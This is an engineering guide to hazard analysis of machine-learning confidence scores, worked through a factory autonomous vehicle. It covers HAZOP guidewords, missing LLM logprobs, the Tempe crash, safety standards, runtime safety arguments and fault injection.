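- **Sensor fusion** that multiplies odds would treat a default of 0 for "clear" as proof that the path is blocked, and a default of 1 as proof that it is clear, whatever the other sensors report. Only 0.5, which multiplies the odds by one, adds no evidence.
- **A gate that expects uncertainty** instead of confidence would read 0 as complete certainty.

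No single number is safe for all of them, so the design has to signal absence separately from a low score. The requirement might read:

> Each verdict carries either a valid score or a status meaning "no score". No component may replace that status with a number. Every user of the score has a documented response to that status.

The separate status also helps whoever has to fix the fault. If the system reports 0 for both a missing score and a low one, that person can't tell whether the equipment needs attention or the picture is hard.

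### Language models that offer no score

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. Many developers have used the logarithms of these probabilities, known as logprobs, as a confidence score. Several leading providers no longer supply logprobs, or supply them only under certain conditions.

OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless they have switched the model's reasoning off. Developers cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. They can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the score then applies to an answer written without reasoning.

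Google added logprobs to Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a later thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs when the older 2.5 Flash did. The answer was that the omission was intended for all 3.X models. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October 2026, is outside that series, so a team that uses it should test separately whether it returns logprobs.

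How a score disappears matters as much as whether it does. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers describe requests that had worked until that day and then failed with an error naming the unsupported feature. *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reports the same overnight change with 2.5 Flash. An error like this stops the program, which is inconvenient but hard to miss.

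Other interfaces omit the score without warning. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude. The layer ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves the field empty. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and its documentation shows sample GPT-5 replies that are complete and otherwise normal but have a null logprobs field.

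Ordinary arithmetic can turn an empty field into full confidence. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, a program adds their logarithms, −0.105 and −0.223, and takes the exponential of the sum to get 0.72. The sum of an empty list is 0, and the exponential of 0 is 1. A program that treats the empty field as an empty list gives every answer without logprobs a score of 1.0, the dangerous default from the factory example, even though nobody chose it. A tester can find this fault in minutes by feeding the program a reply with no logprobs.

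Developers who lose the score have to find a substitute. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a team had used logprobs to rate answers drawn from retrieved documents. It lost them when it moved to GPT-5 mini and asked what else would work. One reply pointed to a non-reasoning variant of GPT-5. A team could also run an open-weight model on its own computers and read the logits directly.

The remaining options, both tested in earlier sections, are to ask the model for a percentage, which can be badly overconfident, or to ask the same question several times and measure agreement. Agreement depends on how much randomness the provider allows. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns one answer per request and, on recent models, rejects any temperature below 1. (This temperature controls how varied the model's answers are and is separate from the one engineers fit for calibration.) Google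 deprecated its equivalent settings in July 2026. A team that relies on agreement should therefore repeat its calibration check whenever the provider changes the model or its defaults.

### Intermittent scores and the Tempe crash

An intermittent score can do more harm than one that stays missing, because other software may start over each time the score returns. The best-documented example of such a restart comes from Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe, although it involved an object's class rather than its confidence score.

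The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did as Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
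| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated Herzberg as a new object, usually with no known movement. When the class stayed the same long enough to build up a history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. The software did not predict in either case that she would cross the road.

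The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Molloy and McDermid write that it did so 1.2 seconds before the impact, but at that point it recognised a bicycle in the car's path. Even the right class might not have been enough, because the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only from an object's measured movement, and only if it kept classifying that object as a pedestrian.

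The lost time mattered because it used up the distance the car needed to stop. From the speeds the NTSB gives, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds beforehand. Within the software's braking limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres, ignoring any processing delay. With 1.2 seconds left, it had only about 22 metres. The software then delayed braking for another second, as designed, to guard against false alarms, and the person supervising the car was looking down until about a second before the impact. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

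This was a fault in classification and tracking, and the NTSB's timeline contains no confidence scores. A flickering score could still cause the same loss of history. For example, a detector might discard boxes scored below 0.50, and a tracker might delete an object as soon as its box disappears. If a person crossing the aisle scores 0.55 and 0.45 in alternate pictures, the tracker records a new object every second picture. It needs two consecutive detections to measure speed, so it never detects that the person is moving. Keeping the history for several pictures after a score drops would solve this, but it would also cause braking for some objects that were never there.

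Flicker can also defeat the gate. Suppose the vehicle examines the same blocked stretch five times as it approaches, and each picture has a one in three chance of scoring 0.96 instead of 0.90. If the gate lets the vehicle proceed after any one passing score, the vehicle will proceed 87% of the time, assuming the pictures are independent. Requiring three passing scores in a row reduces this to 9%. Successive pictures of one pallet are rarely independent, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

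A daily count of missing scores does not distinguish flicker from a single long outage. The count is the same for 200 isolated gaps as for one outage of 200 verdicts, but the isolated gaps could make a tracker lose its history up to 200 times instead of once.

### Part of and other than

"Part of" applies when the score covers only some of what its user needs. A detector might give a pallet a score of 0.97, meaning that the label "pallet" is right 97% of the time. If it places pallets accurately enough only 90% of the time, the label and position are both right in between 87% and 90% of cases. A gate with a threshold of 0.95 would still accept the detection. The team should obtain a separate score for position or redefine the score as the probability that both are right.

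"Other than" applies when the score is the probability of a different event from the one its user assumes. For example, logprobs describe the candidate tokens at each step of writing, according to Google's *Content generation parameters*, so they measure how likely the wording was. A model that divides its probability equally among "clear", "free", "empty" and "unobstructed" gives each word 0.25, even though it is certain of the meaning. After a long passage of mistaken reasoning, the wrong final word may have a probability close to 1 because it follows naturally from the preceding text.

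The score can also come from a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing 3.7 Flash. A site that had calibrated the percentages in 3.7 Flash's replies would then have received percentages from 3.8 Flash without changing its own code. If every reply records which model version produced it, the gate can reject scores from versions that nobody has calibrated.

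### Three entries for the worksheet

| Field | Missing score | Frozen score | Intermittent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | Score sent from the vision model to the gate | Score sent from the vision model to the gate | Scores for successive pictures of one stretch |
| Parameter | Confidence score | Confidence score | Confidence score |
| Guideword | No | No | No (intermittent) |
| Deviation | A verdict has no valid score | A stored picture that should score 0.60 returns another value | The score crosses 0.95 three or more times on one approach |
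| Causes | Lost message; NaN; a processing time limit; an interface that has withdrawn the score | Software fault; rounding; a camera that repeats one image | An object near the threshold; changing light; a poor connection |
| Consequences | With a default of 1.0, up to 160 errors accepted a day instead of 80 | At 0.99, all 430 errors accepted; at 0.60, every verdict referred | The vehicle proceeds on one lucky score; a tracker loses an object's movement |
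| Safeguards | The laser scanner, provided that it can stop the vehicle by itself | The laser scanner, on the same condition | The laser scanner, on the same condition |
| Actions | Add the "no score" status, and test the gate with NaN, null and empty values (control engineer); keep the pictures that arrived without a score (perception engineer) | Run the stored picture every ten minutes (control engineer); check for repeated camera images (perception engineer) | Require several passing scores in a row (control engineer); keep an object's history when its score drops (perception engineer) |

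## Comparing the consequences and setting safety requirements

The five guidewords have produced separate worksheet entries. The team now has to decide which deviations matter most and what to require of the engineers. Condensed to one row per guideword, the worksheet for the factory vehicle comes to this:

| Guideword | Main causes | Consequence in the worked case | Safeguard | Detection test | Requirement needed |
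|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | Overfitting to all-or-nothing labels; conditions missing from the calibration data | 230 errors accepted a day instead of 80 | Laser scanner | 18 or more errors in a daily sample of 1,000 accepted verdicts | A limit on errors among accepted verdicts |
| Less | Too much label smoothing; an old temperature | 6,000 referrals against a capacity of 3,000; 235 errors pass if requests time out to "proceed" | Operator, up to 125 answers an hour; laser scanner | Fewer than 7% of reviewed verdicts at 0.90 are wrong | A limit on referrals; a safe response to unanswered ones |
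| Reverse | A cue that misleads in one area; uncertainty sent in place of confidence | 275 errors accepted a day | Laser scanner, if reflective film does not mislead it too | A smaller share of reviewed verdicts is wrong at 0.60 than at 0.90 | A check of the order in each area |
| Late | Slow computation; a change in inputs, obstacles or vehicles | The vehicle stops too late; 240 errors accepted a day once drift levels off | Laser scanner | Timestamps; the daily sample | A deadline and an expiry date |
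| No | Lost messages; NaN; an interface that has withdrawn the score | 160 errors accepted a day if hard cases default to 1.0 | Laser scanner | NaN, null and empty values fed to the gate; a stored picture every ten minutes | A separate "no score" status |

The laser scanner appears in every row, so one fault in it, such as a dirty window, would remove the main protection against all five deviations. This is easy to miss when the entries are on separate sheets. The detection tests also overlap. The daily sample can reveal an inflated score, a reversed score or an outdated calibration, so a site that can run only one test should probably start with that one.

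### The score as a fault detector

Aravantinos and Schlicht propose a common measure for such comparisons. They treat an uncertainty estimate as a diagnostic mechanism, a runtime check like those engineers add to hardware to catch faults they could not prevent by design. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers list the faults that could cause a dangerous failure, design a way to detect each one, decide how the system should react, and measure the mechanism's diagnostic coverage.

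These mechanisms normally deal with random hardware failures, but a neural network is software. Software faults are systematic, so engineers can reproduce them and are expected to fix them. Aravantinos and Schlicht reply that a network may give different results for two pictures of the same pedestrian when one is slightly shifted, and that nobody can predict which pictures will cause errors. Hardware failures are random in much the same sense, because they depend on physical details that engineers don't know.

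On this view, a fault is either present or absent, and the uncertainty value between 0 and 1 is useful only for detecting it. Aravantinos and Schlicht therefore consider measuring how many faults a threshold catches more promising than establishing what a given value means.

That is a good argument for a gate but a weaker one for a planner, which uses the score's numerical value. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that learned components need calibrated uncertainty because the system has to weigh its options. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer for a better view. If the same score goes to a gate and a planner, a team needs evidence of both coverage and calibration.

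Coverage also depends on what counts as a fault. Aravantinos and Schlicht would list a missed pedestrian and a missed bicycle as separate faults. Suppose 30 of the factory's 430 daily errors concern people and 400 concern objects, and the gate refers 15 of the errors concerning people and 335 of those concerning objects. Overall coverage is still 81%, but coverage for people is only 50%.

A single day's sample gives only a rough estimate of coverage. On an ordinary day, the 1,000 accepted verdicts usually contain between 5 and 15 errors, so the estimate ranges from 74% to 90%. Thirty days of samples narrow the range to about 80–83%.

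### Ranking the deviations

The table gives the gate's diagnostic coverage in each worked case and the errors that pass with nobody checking them. For "less", the assumption is that unanswered requests time out to "proceed".

| Case | Diagnostic coverage | ECE | Referrals a day | Errors that pass unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 81% | 0 | 2,000 | 80 |
| More | 47% | 0.014 | 500 | 230 |
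| Less | 91% before overload | 0.036 | 6,000 | 235 |
| Reverse | 36% | 0.039 | 2,000 | 275 |
| Late, once drift levels off | 59% | 0.016 | 2,000 | 240 |
| No, hard cases default to 1.0 | 63% | 0.008 | 1,800 | 160 |

An understated score gives higher coverage than an accurate one, but coverage includes every error the gate refers, even if the request to the operator then times out. When half the requests time out, the gate and the operator together catch only 195 of the 430 errors, or 45%.

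Coverage is also a proportion, so it can hide a rise in the number of errors. Drift raised the total number of errors from 430 to 590, so more errors pass under drift than with the inflated score, even though coverage is 12 percentage points higher.

Calibration error happens to rank the five deviations in nearly the right order, but this does not hold for other versions of the same faults. If software fills in 0 for 200 random missing scores, the ECE is 0.019 and only 78 errors pass, slightly fewer than usual. A score frozen at 0.99 has an ECE of 0.033, lower than the reversed score's, yet all 430 errors pass.

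The number of unchecked errors is a better basis for ranking, provided that the team also considers how long each fault would last. If someone labels each daily sample by the next day, the slow drift causes 528 extra errors before the alarm, the reversed score about 390 and the inflated score about 320. The operator's own reviews reveal the understated score within a day, after about 155 extra errors, and a counter reveals missing scores within minutes. Drift ranks worst because it takes ten days to reach the alarm level. A team may still put the reversed score first if people often work in the packing hall, where 200 of the 275 accepted errors occur.

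### When the score fails along with the model

The gate is supposed to protect the vehicle from the vision model's mistakes, but the verdict and the score come from the same picture, network and training data. In the packing hall, reflective film causes both the wrong verdict and the high score. Safety engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it can make a risk calculation far too optimistic.

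The presentation by Chambers includes such a calculation, a layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The method starts with the frequency of an initial event and multiplies it by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. In one scenario, concept drift causes a navigation error that could lead to a collision with an object:

| Event or safeguard | Probability of failure | Remaining frequency a year |
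|---|---|---|
| Drift causes a navigation error | – | 0.1 |
| The vehicle's own anomaly detection | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Remote override by an operator | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Separate lidar collision avoidance | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

The resulting frequency is 1E-6 per year, ten times lower than the target of 1E-5. However, Chambers warns that the anomaly detection layer could fail along with the main model. Without credit for that layer, the frequency is 1E-5 per year, which meets the target with no margin.

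The emergency stop may also not be independent of the remote override. It is independent of the AI software, as the table states, but someone has to press it. If both layers depend on the same tired or distracted operator, a cautious team would count them as one. That change alone also raises the frequency to 1E-5. If the team removes credit for the anomaly detection as well, the frequency is 1E-4, ten times the target.

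In general, the multiplication is valid only if each probability describes the cases in which the earlier layers have already failed:

$$f = f_0 \prod_{i} P(\text{layer } i \text{ fails} \mid \text{all earlier layers have failed})$$

Here f₀ is the frequency of the initial event. If the anomaly detection missed half the errors caused by drift instead of one in ten, the result would be 5E-6. That still meets the target, but only by a factor of two instead of ten.

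In the same terms, the factory's gate fails on 19% of wrong verdicts on an ordinary day and on 64% after the scores swap. A team that entered the 19% figure from a calibration report in the table would understate the risk after the swap, when the gate is needed most. Chambers calls the worksheet conceptual, and its round numbers are assumptions, so the exercise is useful for seeing which assumption the result depends on.

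### Safeguards compared by independence

For each safeguard, the team can ask what it shares with the vision model:

| Safeguard | Shared with the vision model | How both could fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence gate | Picture, network and training data | Film that looks like floor produces a wrong verdict and a high score |
| Input check | Picture, and often training data | A new object differs only in features that the network ignores |
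| Human review | Picture, and the gate's choice of verdicts | The operator never sees a confident error |
| Laser scanner with its own stop circuit | Scene and brakes | Film misleads both sensors, or the brakes fail |
| Fixed speed limit in the motor controller | Brakes | The brakes fail |

Input checks are less independent than they look. The National Academies report explains that a network learns only the features its training task requires. If a new object differs from familiar ones in some other feature, the network's internal description of it may look normal, and a novelty detector that relies on that description will miss it. Engineers can test the detector on novelties they have held back, but they cannot check before deployment whether future novelties will resemble those. A detector that checks whether the vehicle is still within its intended conditions has the same weakness if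 it uses machine learning.

A simpler input check can avoid part of this problem. For example, a light meter can trigger a referral for every verdict made below a set brightness. This check does not depend on the model's training data, but it covers only one known cause.

The speed limit reduces the harm from every deviation and gives the other safeguards more time, although it doesn't detect anything itself. It has to be permanent or triggered by something other than the score. If the vehicle slows down only when the score is low, an inflated score disables the speed limit as well as the gate.

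An operator reviewing pictures may recognise film that has caused the network to make an error, but in the factory the gate determines which pictures the operator sees. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA (2026) adds that people may trust a system's output too much or too little. Sending the operator a random sample of accepted verdicts makes the review less dependent on the score.

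### Turning rows into requirements

A derived safety requirement is one that engineers place on a component because the hazard analysis showed it was needed. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. The hazard is that the car misidentifies a similar road nearby as the motorway. The paper therefore derives a requirement for an "inside the permitted area" confidence score. The system has to compute the score at least five times a second, and if it falls below 0.80, the car has to request a safe state within 100 milliseconds by alerting the driver and slowing down.

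This requirement is a good model because a tester can check the rate, the threshold, the response and the deadline. But it does not require a score of 0.80 to correspond to any particular error rate, so a score frozen at 0.99 would always satisfy it. A requirement for the response to a low score therefore needs a second requirement that limits errors when the score is high.

The same list sets two limits that can conflict. It requires at least 99% accuracy and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the system makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The two limits are compatible only if the second takes precedence, or if "false classification" means a whole episode of errors. A requirement therefore has to state whether it counts single classifications or episodes.

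The five rows could become these requirements for the factory. The limits come from the worked example, except for the 30-day expiry and the limit of 20 errors in each area, which are illustrative.

| Guideword | Poor wording | Measurable wording |
|---|---|---|
| More | The score shall be well calibrated. | Of 1,000 accepted verdicts drawn at random each day, at most 17 are wrong. If more are wrong, vehicles run at half speed until engineers have found and corrected the cause. |
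| Less | The score shall not cause unnecessary stops. | The gate refers at most 125 verdicts in any hour, and no unanswered request times out to "proceed". |
| Reverse | Right answers shall generally score higher than wrong ones. | Before a retrained model enters service, tests in every area show a lower error rate at 0.99 than at 0.60, and at most 20 errors in 1,000 accepted verdicts. |
| Late | The score shall be up to date. | The gate refers any verdict whose score arrives more than 250 milliseconds after the picture. The calibration expires after 30 days, or at once if vehicles, lighting or layout change; vehicles then run at half speed until a labelled check is complete. |
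| No | The system shall handle missing scores safely. | The gate refers every verdict with a missing, null, NaN or out-of-range score, in every test that injects one. |

A good system would meet all of the poorly worded requirements, but no test result could show that a bad system had failed them. Even a system with the smaller form of the packing-hall fault would meet "generally score higher", since the AUROC for the whole site was 0.79.

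Someone other than the model's developers should collect the test data. The National Academies report recommends a separate verification team that writes its own data requirements. It adds that calibration needs comparatively little data, but that the data must match what the system encounters in use.

Abbaspour and colleagues suggest tightening the requirements if tests show too much risk, for example by raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. The team should first check the order of the scores, because a higher threshold may remove few errors. In the packing hall after the swap, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 cut accepted errors only from 205 to 200 and gave the operator 500 more pictures a day to check.

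### What standards and guidance require

An overconfident score can cause a collision without any component breaking. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it does not address that case well. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards from a system that works as built but not well enough. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, a developer has to assess the remaining risk whenever a hazard could injure someone and is not generally controllable. The developer then sets acceptance criteria and breaks them down into targets for particular driving situations.

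In the motorway example, the hazard received no safety integrity level under ISO 26262, because the driver is responsible for checking that the road is suitable. ISO 21448 still required further assessment of the hazard, which led to the requirement for the confidence score. A team that skipped every component without an integrity level would have missed this requirement.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. It addresses "output insufficiencies" and describes properties that developers can use to argue that a system is free of unreasonable risk. The contents list of a 2024 ISO draft includes clauses on restricting these insufficiencies, designing metrics and thresholds, and deriving safety requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues list HAZOP among the suitable methods for analysing an AI model. ISO/PAS 8800 applies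 to mass-produced road vehicles, so the factory could borrow from it but not claim to comply. ISO already marks it for revision.

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the standard sets neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable levels of risk, so developers have to justify their own. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes UL 4600 as filling a gap that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave at higher levels of automation.

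UL 4600 also introduced safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim in the safety case. According to UL, the third edition defines one form more precisely. A common example of an early-warning indicator is the number of low-confidence classifications, which in the factory is the number of referrals. This number would be a poor warning on its own because it rises only when the score is understated. It falls from 2,000 to 500 when the score is inflated, and stays at 2,000 when the score is reversed or the calibration is outdated.

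European aviation guidance is not yet final. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07) and published a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper in June 2026. In its conference paper, EASA asks how an operator will detect data drift and declining performance, and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. For AI tools that aviation organisations use, EASA distinguishes between outputs that someone fully and independently verifies and outputs that people rely on without such a check. A tool may need no formal qualification if its outputs are verified in this way. By that test, the factory's 8,000 accepted verdicts should get far more assurance work than its 2,000 referrals.

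### Updating the safety argument during operation

A safety case written before deployment can become wrong while the vehicle is in service. Several recent methods therefore give each claim a measure of confidence that it is true, and revise that measure as evidence arrives. This measure is separate from the model's confidence score.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, split that confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With r successes and s failures, they are

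$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The example system detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance. During simulated driving, a monitor processes ten frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half the nearby cones.

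Suppose two of the ten frames are violations. Adding eight successes and two failures to the earlier counts would lower the belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. After adding the new evidence, Herd and Heinemann also move part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the latest window. That disbelief is 2/12 here, and if the same share of the belief moved, the belief would drop to about 0.80. Belief recovers gradually when violations stop.

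The fast response means that the result is no longer an ordinary statistical estimate and that chance violations are penalized too. The factory's daily sample would give a false alarm about once in 70 days even if the score were perfect. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop persists. Their method also assumes that successive windows are independent, and their monitor had the true position of every cone because the road was simulated, whereas the factory would have to wait for labels.

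Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, add evidence that a model's own score lacks. For a self-parking car, they use a fault tree to find conditions that could cause a collision, such as fog, poor lighting or a wet surface. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, then combines current measurements of these conditions with uncertainty about the model and its data to produce a safety estimate with a margin of uncertainty.

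They also used a decision tree to refine the permitted conditions based on simulated drives, and its rules need checking. If the fog variable is visibility in metres, as it is elsewhere in the paper, one pair of rules permits driving in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2,600 metres but forbids it when visibility is better.

Pooling evidence from every condition can hide a local failure, much as a site-wide AUROC can. In *CUBICS*, Herd and colleagues keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions. They tested a detector on road photographs, and it found 65% of people overall. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, and the method estimated a detection rate of 25%. That estimate has a wide margin of error because there were so few cases, but even the upper end is well below 65%. The data included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A plain percentage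 would have given a detection rate of zero, but the method estimated one in three and assigned two thirds of the total weight to uncertainty.

When the system is unsure which conditions apply, CUBICS divides the evidence between them. If there is an 80% chance that the vehicle was in the loading bay and a 20% chance that it was in the main hall, a wrong verdict counts as 0.8 of a failure for the bay and 0.2 for the hall. Confidently wrong labels for the conditions distort the estimates more. When Herd and colleagues assigned results from clear days to foggy dawns, even a small amount of misplaced evidence raised the estimate for foggy dawns, because there was so little real evidence for those conditions. The factory should therefore take the vehicle's location from floor markers or wheel sensors, not from the vision model whose errors it is counting.

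## Checking whether the study is complete

No test can prove that a hazard study found everything. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the predicted causes with the hazards reported over a system's lifetime, but a factory has to judge the study before the vehicle starts work. Qi and colleagues also call the existing guidewords unproven for machine learning. A reviewer can still check whether the team carried out each step properly and whether the safeguards work.

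### Tests for a reviewer

The factory's worksheet would fail several of these tests:

| Step | Test | Factory worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the score | Every program or person that reads the score has its own rows | Fails: sensor fusion appears only as a consequence in the gate's "more" row |
| Value deviations | Every entry for a high, low, reversed or outdated score names a group of verdicts and a measure | Passes |
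| Omitted guidewords | Each has a written reason | Fails: the worksheet gives none |
| Subgroups | The team examined each area and unusual condition, or recorded why it could not | Partly: the loading bay has its own sample of accepted verdicts, but the packing hall does not |
| Safeguards | Someone has tested each safeguard against the deviation in its row | Fails: the scanner test on wrapped pallets is still an action |

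The "more" row lists the camera overriding the laser scanner "if the system fuses them", so a reviewer should ask whether the system does. The reviewer can also search the software for every program that reads the score. This may reveal a dashboard or a route planner that nobody mentioned in the meeting.

"Not applicable" is not a reason for omitting a guideword, because nobody can check it. Writing out the reasons for the six remaining classical words shows that some of them need rows after all:

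| Guideword | Decision for the factory's gate |
|---|---|
| As well as | Add a row: during an update, the old and new models may both send a score for one verdict |
| Part of | Omit for the gate, which needs only the probability that the stretch is clear; reconsider for any user that needs an object's position |
| Other than | Add a row: the score may come from a model version that nobody has calibrated |
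| Early | Omit: a score cannot precede its picture, and arriving ahead of the deadline does no harm |
| Before, after | Omit if the gate checks picture numbers, which reveal scores that arrive out of order |

### Changes that reopen the study

A new model means reviewing every row again, because both its mistakes and its scores may differ. A new user of the score needs a full set of rows, even if the model and the gate stay the same.

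A new threshold changes which deviations matter. If the factory lowered its threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, inflating scores of 0.90 to 0.99 would become harmless, because the gate would accept both scores. Inflating the 0.60 group to 0.90 would now let all 430 errors through, but the worksheet's figures for "more" would still cover only the first fault.

When the system moves to a new operating area, the study team reviews the rows for high, low, reversed and outdated scores again. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) bases its reliability estimates on an operational profile, a description of how people will use the software. The same model can therefore have a different error rate on a new route.

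The 30-day expiry of the calibration requires a new measurement, unlike these four changes, which require another meeting. Guiochet numbered every worksheet line and linked it to the hazards and recommendations that came from it, which made later updates easier. Each of his three robot projects needed two or three rounds of updates.

### Injecting the deviations

A team can test a worksheet entry by deliberately causing the deviation and checking the response. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) specifies each injected fault by its variable, error size, trigger and duration. These properties also suit accidental faults. For the factory, the team might raise the score from 0.90 to 0.99 whenever the vehicle is in the loading bay, for one working day.

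The hazard study is a good source of trigger conditions for fault injection. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) took its faults and trigger conditions from a hazard analysis because injecting faults at random might take a long time to produce a hazardous scene.

Recorded pictures with known outcomes are enough to test the gate and the alarms. The team needs a simulator to see what happens after the vehicle brakes, because a recording does not change when the vehicle brakes.

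| Guideword | Injected change | Test setting | Response required |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Report 0.99 for the 1,500 verdicts at 0.90 | Recorded data | The daily sample triggers its alarm on about nine days in ten |
| More | Report "clear" at 0.99 with a pallet in the way | Simulator, then a closed aisle | The laser scanner stops the vehicle by itself |
| Less | Report 0.90 for 4,000 verdicts at 0.99 | Simulator with an operator queue | Unanswered requests end in a stop at a marked refuge |
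| Reverse | Exchange the scores of the film-wrapped bay and the worn aisle | Recorded data | The reviewed error rate at 0.60 falls below the rate at 0.90 and triggers the alarm |
| Late | Delay each score by 300 milliseconds | Simulator | The gate refers the verdict in time for the vehicle to stop |
| Late | Relabel old pictures as if the vehicle had a wider trailer | Recorded data | The daily sample shows the rise in errors |
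| No | Send NaN, null and out-of-range values, then a frozen 0.99 | Software test | The gate refers the invalid values; the stored picture exposes the frozen score within ten minutes |

The scanner test matters most because the scanner appears in every row, and it needs many trials. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches* repeated each configuration ten times. Ten successful stops out of ten would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%. To support the 1% failure probability that Chambers assumed for lidar collision avoidance, the scanner would have to stop the vehicle in all of 299 independent trials.

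The team also needs runs without any injected fault. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used 50 such runs for each driving scenario, and none was hazardous.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) used a much larger baseline of 8,695 simulated runs. In each run, a self-driving car had to cross a street on which five other vehicles had the right of way. In another 9,661 runs, they injected errors into the information passing from perception to control, which tripled the overall odds of a collision.

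| Injected fault | Odds of a collision relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicles | 5.20 |
| Non-existent vehicles | 2.23 |
| Positions rotated 25° to the right | 7.23 |
| Positions rotated 25° to the left | 0.81 (not significant) |
| Delay of 0.58 seconds | 3.00 |
| Delay of 0.29 seconds | 0.65 (not significant) |

Errors of the same size were dangerous in one direction and had no detectable effect on collisions in the other. This supports testing "more" and "less" separately, although which direction was dangerous probably depended on the layout of the junction.

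The car also came closer to other vehicles in the runs designated for permanent faults, but the faults cannot explain the whole difference. The software decided at random, once at the start of each run, whether to inject a fault, with an average probability of about 18%. The minimum distance in these runs averaged 1.73 metres less than the baseline of 8.62 metres. If only the runs with a fault accounted for this, their minimum distance would have fallen by an average of about 9.5 metres. That is impossible because it exceeds the baseline, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs.

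The collision results are more reliable because the odds of a collision also rose with the probability of injection, from 0.64 times the baseline at 1% to 8.53 times at 50%. The factory can avoid the problem by passing its baseline runs through the same injection software with the fault size set to zero.

Nascimento and colleagues took the vehicles' positions from the simulator and added sensor error, rather than testing a trained model. They also did not inject a confidence score, so their study supports the technique but provides little evidence about how often a bad score would cause a collision.

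### Objections to guidewords

One objection is that the results depend on who is in the room. Guiochet agrees that a HAZOP depends greatly on the analyst and on how the team works together. In his three projects, a different analyst examined how messages between a person and a robot could go wrong:

| Project | Deviations considered | Deviations the analyst interpreted | Share | Hazards in the final list |
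|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS, a factory robot | 1,397 | 589 | 42% | 21 |
| MIRAS, a walking aid | 676 | 163 | 24% | 16 |
| SAPHARI, a factory robot | 2,196 | 87 | 4% | 28 |

Both the robots and the analysts differed between projects, so these figures do not isolate the analyst's influence. They do show that the number of completed rows is a poor measure of thoroughness, since the project with the fewest interpreted message deviations had the longest list of hazards. A better check is to have a second team fill in the worksheet separately and then compare the results.

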